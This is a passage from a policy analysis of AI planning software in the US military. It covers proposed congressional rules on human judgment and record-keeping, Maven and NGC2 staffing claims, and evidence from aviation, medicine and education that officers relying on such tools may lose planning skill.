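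That wording would cover CSBA's control system and the software in the first four cases, whatever class the weapon belongs to. It would probably cover the sensor case too, when the drones are looking for something to attack. Bryan Clark, one of the control system's inventors and now at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change". He explained that planners used to bring together experts from many fields, with checks built into the process, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. In the 2020 study, he and his co-authors hoped that explanations attached to each plan would deal with much of this problem.

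William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but told the magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months. Both concerns are reasons to require tests and record-keeping by law but set technical thresholds in a document that the department reviews every year.

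The Senate Armed Services Committee focused more on weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft the committee finished on 10 June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would log failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

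One clause of the bill goes beyond weapons and would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't explain what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS. Putting the phrase into law makes it harder to drop, but an officer with 40 targets on her screen would know no more than before about how thoroughly to check each one. The requirement for records could do more in practice. If it also applies to planning software, investigators could compare what the software recommended with what people changed, and see how long they took.

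The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation would do the testing. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the law could give the office more work while its budget shrinks.

House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final text in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defense spending. Until they do, none of these provisions is binding, and the House language on planning software could still be dropped.

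## What happens to staffs and to commanders' skill

When Bryan Clark said that planners used to bring together experts from many fields, he was describing a military staff, the people who help a commander but don't command anything themselves. US headquarters divide their staffs into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics, plans, communications and other functions. CSBA's control system would take over much of these sections' work. Officers learn to judge plans partly by doing that work.

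### What a staff does

If the harbour officer had a full staff, her intelligence officer would estimate how many launchers the battery has and tell her how sure he was. Her logistics officer would work out how long the boats could stay at sea. The planners would turn her tasks into several courses of action and play each one out on a map, usually with the intelligence officer playing the enemy. Other staff would check that no drone crossed a neighbouring unit's line of fire, and would send the orders. Somebody might also tell her that her favourite plan was bad. Staffs rarely make dissent a formal job, though some headquarters have had trained "red teams" for it.

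| Staff work | What the control system would take over | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | The state of friendly units, and each plan's chance of success | Estimate the enemy's strength |
| Options | Devising the courses of action | Choose the overall approach and the tasks |
| Coordination | Matching units to tasks, and later sending the orders | Deal with allies, civilians and other headquarters |
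| Dissent | Nothing, though it may explain its own plans | Object, if anyone is there to do so |

Junior leaders in CSBA's concept might have no intelligence officer to help them estimate the enemy's strength. Clark and colleagues note that small units may lack the communications equipment and living space for a commander and staff. On the lieutenant's patrol boat, any crew member who was free might have to do the staff work.

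### Commanders for every kind of unit

CSBA also wants to change the structure above the lieutenant. A US joint task force, which combines several services for one operation, usually has separate commanders for its land, sea and air forces under one overall commander. Clark and colleagues would replace these component commanders with several interdependent joint task force commanders, each with a mix of land, sea, air and other units. They expect this to make the force more adaptable and harder for an enemy to understand.

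Besides passing orders down, a component headquarters supplies expertise. The air commander has usually spent a career with aircraft and has specialists who know what each type can do. The headquarters also divides scarce aircraft, such as refuelling tankers, among everyone who wants them. If six interdependent commanders need the same tanker, either a superior or a formula must decide who gets it. In CSBA's wargames, a command cell acted as the superior and assigned the large ships and aircraft to the planning cells.

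The new structure would also spread expertise more thinly. A naval officer with a mixed force would have to judge plans that use ground-launched missiles and jamming drones, and the specialists who understand them might work for someone else. But more officers would command mixed forces early in their careers and get practice making decisions. Clark and colleagues say the changes to doctrine need more study and suggest starting with an experimental force.

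### Twenty people and two thousand

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which it helped develop, to match the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

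Probasco's team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She gives no source for the comparison and doesn't say whether the two cells matched in speed, accuracy or number of targets. The comparison is also between the members of one cell and all the staff who supported another. Engineers from the software companies worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and it is unclear whether the 20 includes any of them. The corps developed Maven largely through exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell chose real targets in a war.

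The claim of a hundredfold reduction therefore comes from people close to the project, though even a tenfold reduction would be large. It also covers only targeting, and a corps headquarters needs many other people to plan, move supplies and deal with neighbouring units.

Much of the saving probably came from moving information faster. Before Maven, soldiers collected and processed the data, asked for permission to fire and matched munitions to targets largely by hand. The software highlights images for analysts to check, then passes a request through the chain of command to the firing unit. Staff who no longer retype coordinates lose little practice in judgment, but they lose more when software devises the whole plan.

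Army leaders hoped to use Maven to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on choosing or dismissing targets. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### More output from the same headquarters

Newer systems could reduce staff work in a similar way. According to the U.S. Army, NGC2 replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data. That should save staff sections a lot of copying between systems. But the Army's main claims are that commanders decide faster and that units can attack more targets in less time. It hasn't claimed that a division can manage with a smaller staff.

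Headquarters experiments have mostly measured output too. A headquarters that worked five times as fast, like the team in the Air Force's May 2026 experiment, could reassign four out of five people, or keep them all and do five times as much work. It could also give the same number of taskings more thought, but none of the published results measure that.

NGC2 will take years to reach most of the Army. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in August 2026 that the Army had no detailed schedule or lifetime cost estimate for this. The equipment for a single division, the 4th Infantry Division, costs more than $1 billion. In October, the head of the formation responsible for fielding the system said its timing depended on resources (Ceder 2026, *Timing to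 roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Maven is further along. The corps's version had no guaranteed long-term funding in 2024, but the Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

### Where the judgment comes from

Officers learn to judge plans partly by making them. A captain whose plan sends trucks over a bridge that can't bear their weight will check the bridges next time. If the control system makes the plans, fewer captains will have that experience. But CSBA's division of labor still needs officers who can recognize and reject a bad plan.

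The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. The people who supervised the first automated plants still had the skills they had gained by running plants by hand, but later generations of supervisors would not have them.

Trials of planning software in the 2020s have the same advantage as those early plants. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the development of Maven for the corps's artillery, had already coordinated artillery and other fire support for a battalion and for a joint task force. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off for that reason. They could do this because they knew what a correct result looked like. Trials with such people may overestimate how well the software would work with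 officers who learned the job on it.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that staff work teaches judgment. Much of that work consists of updating slides and chasing reports, which teaches little about war. Officers also learn from exercises, commanding small units, and watching other people's plans fail. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these contributes.

CSBA's junior leaders would also start without the planning skills that a colonel might lose. US Army officers usually do their first serious staff planning as captains. A lieutenant with a control system would be approving plans for boats, drones and jammers before the stage at which officers now learn to write them, and he might never learn without a later staff job.

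### Pilots

Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

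That result is a problem for CSBA because the skills that suffered most are the closest to a commander's. An officer checking a plan has to keep track of where everything is and notice when one of her sources is wrong. The researchers also suggested that pilots might keep these skills if they stayed actively involved in supervising the automation. This would favour a control system whose users compare and edit plans over one whose users mostly approve them.

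The study was small, however, and all the pilots had learned to fly by hand. They also fly similar routes repeatedly, whereas a naval officer may never attack a missile battery in her career. The pilots' results are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an officer would lose a skill she had rarely used.

### Doctors

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,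 in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) asked whether the technology could be making doctors less skilled. The Polish study can't settle that because it wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

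A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

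| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. They didn't clearly keep the gain afterward, but they didn't fall below their starting point. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

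Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. CSBA's commander is more like the Polish doctors, since she would use the control system nearly every day and occasionally have to manage without trusting it.

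Neither study of doctors tested quite what an officer has to do. The doctors had to find growths without help, but an officer has to notice that the software is wrong while it is still running, because each unit carries a copy that keeps working under jamming. Doctors can also send a growth to a laboratory to learn what it was, whereas an officer who rejects a plan will rarely learn whether it would have worked. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial can't show what happens to people who use the software from the start.

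### Students and officers

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with a version designed to give hints. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but in a later exam without it, those students scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the later harm.

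The size of the effect won't transfer to battle planning, because school mathematics has right answers and battle plans mostly don't, but the mechanism might. A lieutenant who asks for a plan and gets three finished ones is like the students with the ordinary chatbot. Software that first asked him what the enemy would do if he attacked from the sea would be closer to the tutor.

Direct evidence about officers is lacking. The Air Force's DASH experiments didn't measure how well crews planned after months of using the software. Park and colleagues describe research that tests how language models reason in simulated crises, and write that an AI design covering the whole planning process "remains largely unexplored". A useful experiment would give a planning tool to some staff college students for a year but not to others, then test how well both groups plan without it and find errors in its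 plans.

### What a loss of skill would do

Such a loss would matter more when more of the software's plans are bad. As a rough illustration, suppose an officer catches half of the bad plans, as in the earlier example, and this ability falls by a fifth, the relative drop in the Polish study, so that she catches 40 percent. If 3 percent of 1,000 plans are bad, 18 get past her instead of 15. If an enemy has corrupted the data and 30 percent are bad, 180 get past her instead of 150.

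The loss adds three bad plans in the first case and 30 in the second, so it does harm mainly when the software performs worst. A peacetime trial with good data would make the loss look trivial. It would also be unlikely to reveal that officers could no longer catch errors, because the software would make so few.

### The case for smaller staffs

Staffs are slow and easy to find. CSBA argues that US theatre commands can decide only as fast as their planning staffs, and hundreds of people with vehicles, generators and radios are hard to hide. In *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (2023), Beagle, Slider and Arrol describe how Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian command posts around Chornobaivka, near Kherson, in 2022. They warn that American command posts share some of the same weaknesses.

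*Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that AI agents could take over routine staff tasks and allow smaller command posts that are harder to destroy. It drew on workshops and wargames about a conflict with China. Like CSBA's games, such exercises can show that an arrangement is plausible, but not what skills its officers would have ten years later.

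Software could also teach officers faster than staff work does. A full planning exercise takes days, and an officer may do only a few a year. With a simulator she could try dozens of plans in a week, see how each might fail, and change one assumption at a time. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. The players' moves improved and became more novel after programs stronger than any person appeared. CSBA hopes for the same change in commanders' decisions.

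But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and an officer who trains on a battle simulator can learn to exploit the simulator. Professional Go players also train with the programs but compete without them, so they can't rely on them during a match, whereas CSBA's officers would have the software in both training and battle.

The Norwegian results give CSBA some support, because the software helped the less experienced doctors but not the experienced ones. If planning software works the same way, junior leaders are the right people to give it to. But the doctors' gain was clear only while the software was on, so those leaders might depend on it for as long as they command.

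Clark and colleagues say that much current training emphasizes uniformity and process, and suggest that commanders could instead use the attention that software frees to practise writing creative task orders and adapting to new situations under stress. That would suit people who already know what their units can do, but a lieutenant who has never worked out how far a loaded drone can fly may write a creative order that no drone can carry out. Clark and colleagues also expect mosaic warfare to require more capable recruits and to raise the cost of attracting and keeping them, which would use up some of the savings from smaller staffs.

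### Practising without the software

Other professions schedule practice without their tools. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation requirement in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with GPS.

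Practicing planning by hand need not take much time at the lowest level. Crews in the third DASH experiment took about 19 minutes to draw up their courses of action by hand. If a lieutenant's cell planned 200 small attacks a year in exercises and did one in ten by hand, the hand planning would take a little over six hours a year. Planning a large operation by hand takes days, so a division might do it only once or twice a year.

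Planning by hand teaches an officer to make plans, but she also needs practice in rejecting bad ones. Airport security software gives screeners similar practice by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then showing the screeners whether they caught them. A control system in training mode could propose a flawed plan, such as one that depends on a day-old photograph or a boat without enough fuel. The officer would find out at once whether she had caught the error, which she rarely does in real operations. Instructors would have to keep inventing new kinds of errors, or she would learn to look only for the familiar ones.

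The armed forces have moved faster to supply the software than to limit its effect on skills. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to commercial language models through a site called GenAI.mil, and the Army announced a career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. Those specialists should help units understand the tools, but understanding the tools doesn't make a unit able to plan without them. The Army's jamming exercises make soldiers work without their usual links, but the soldiers mostly practise keeping communications going.

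The Army cannot put this off indefinitely. An officer usually takes about 17 years to reach battalion command, so a lieutenant who joins in 2032, when the Army hopes to finish equipping its divisions with NGC2, would command a battalion in about 2049. The captains who learned to plan by hand in the mid-2020s are best placed to write the exercises and judge the results, but most of them could have retired by then.
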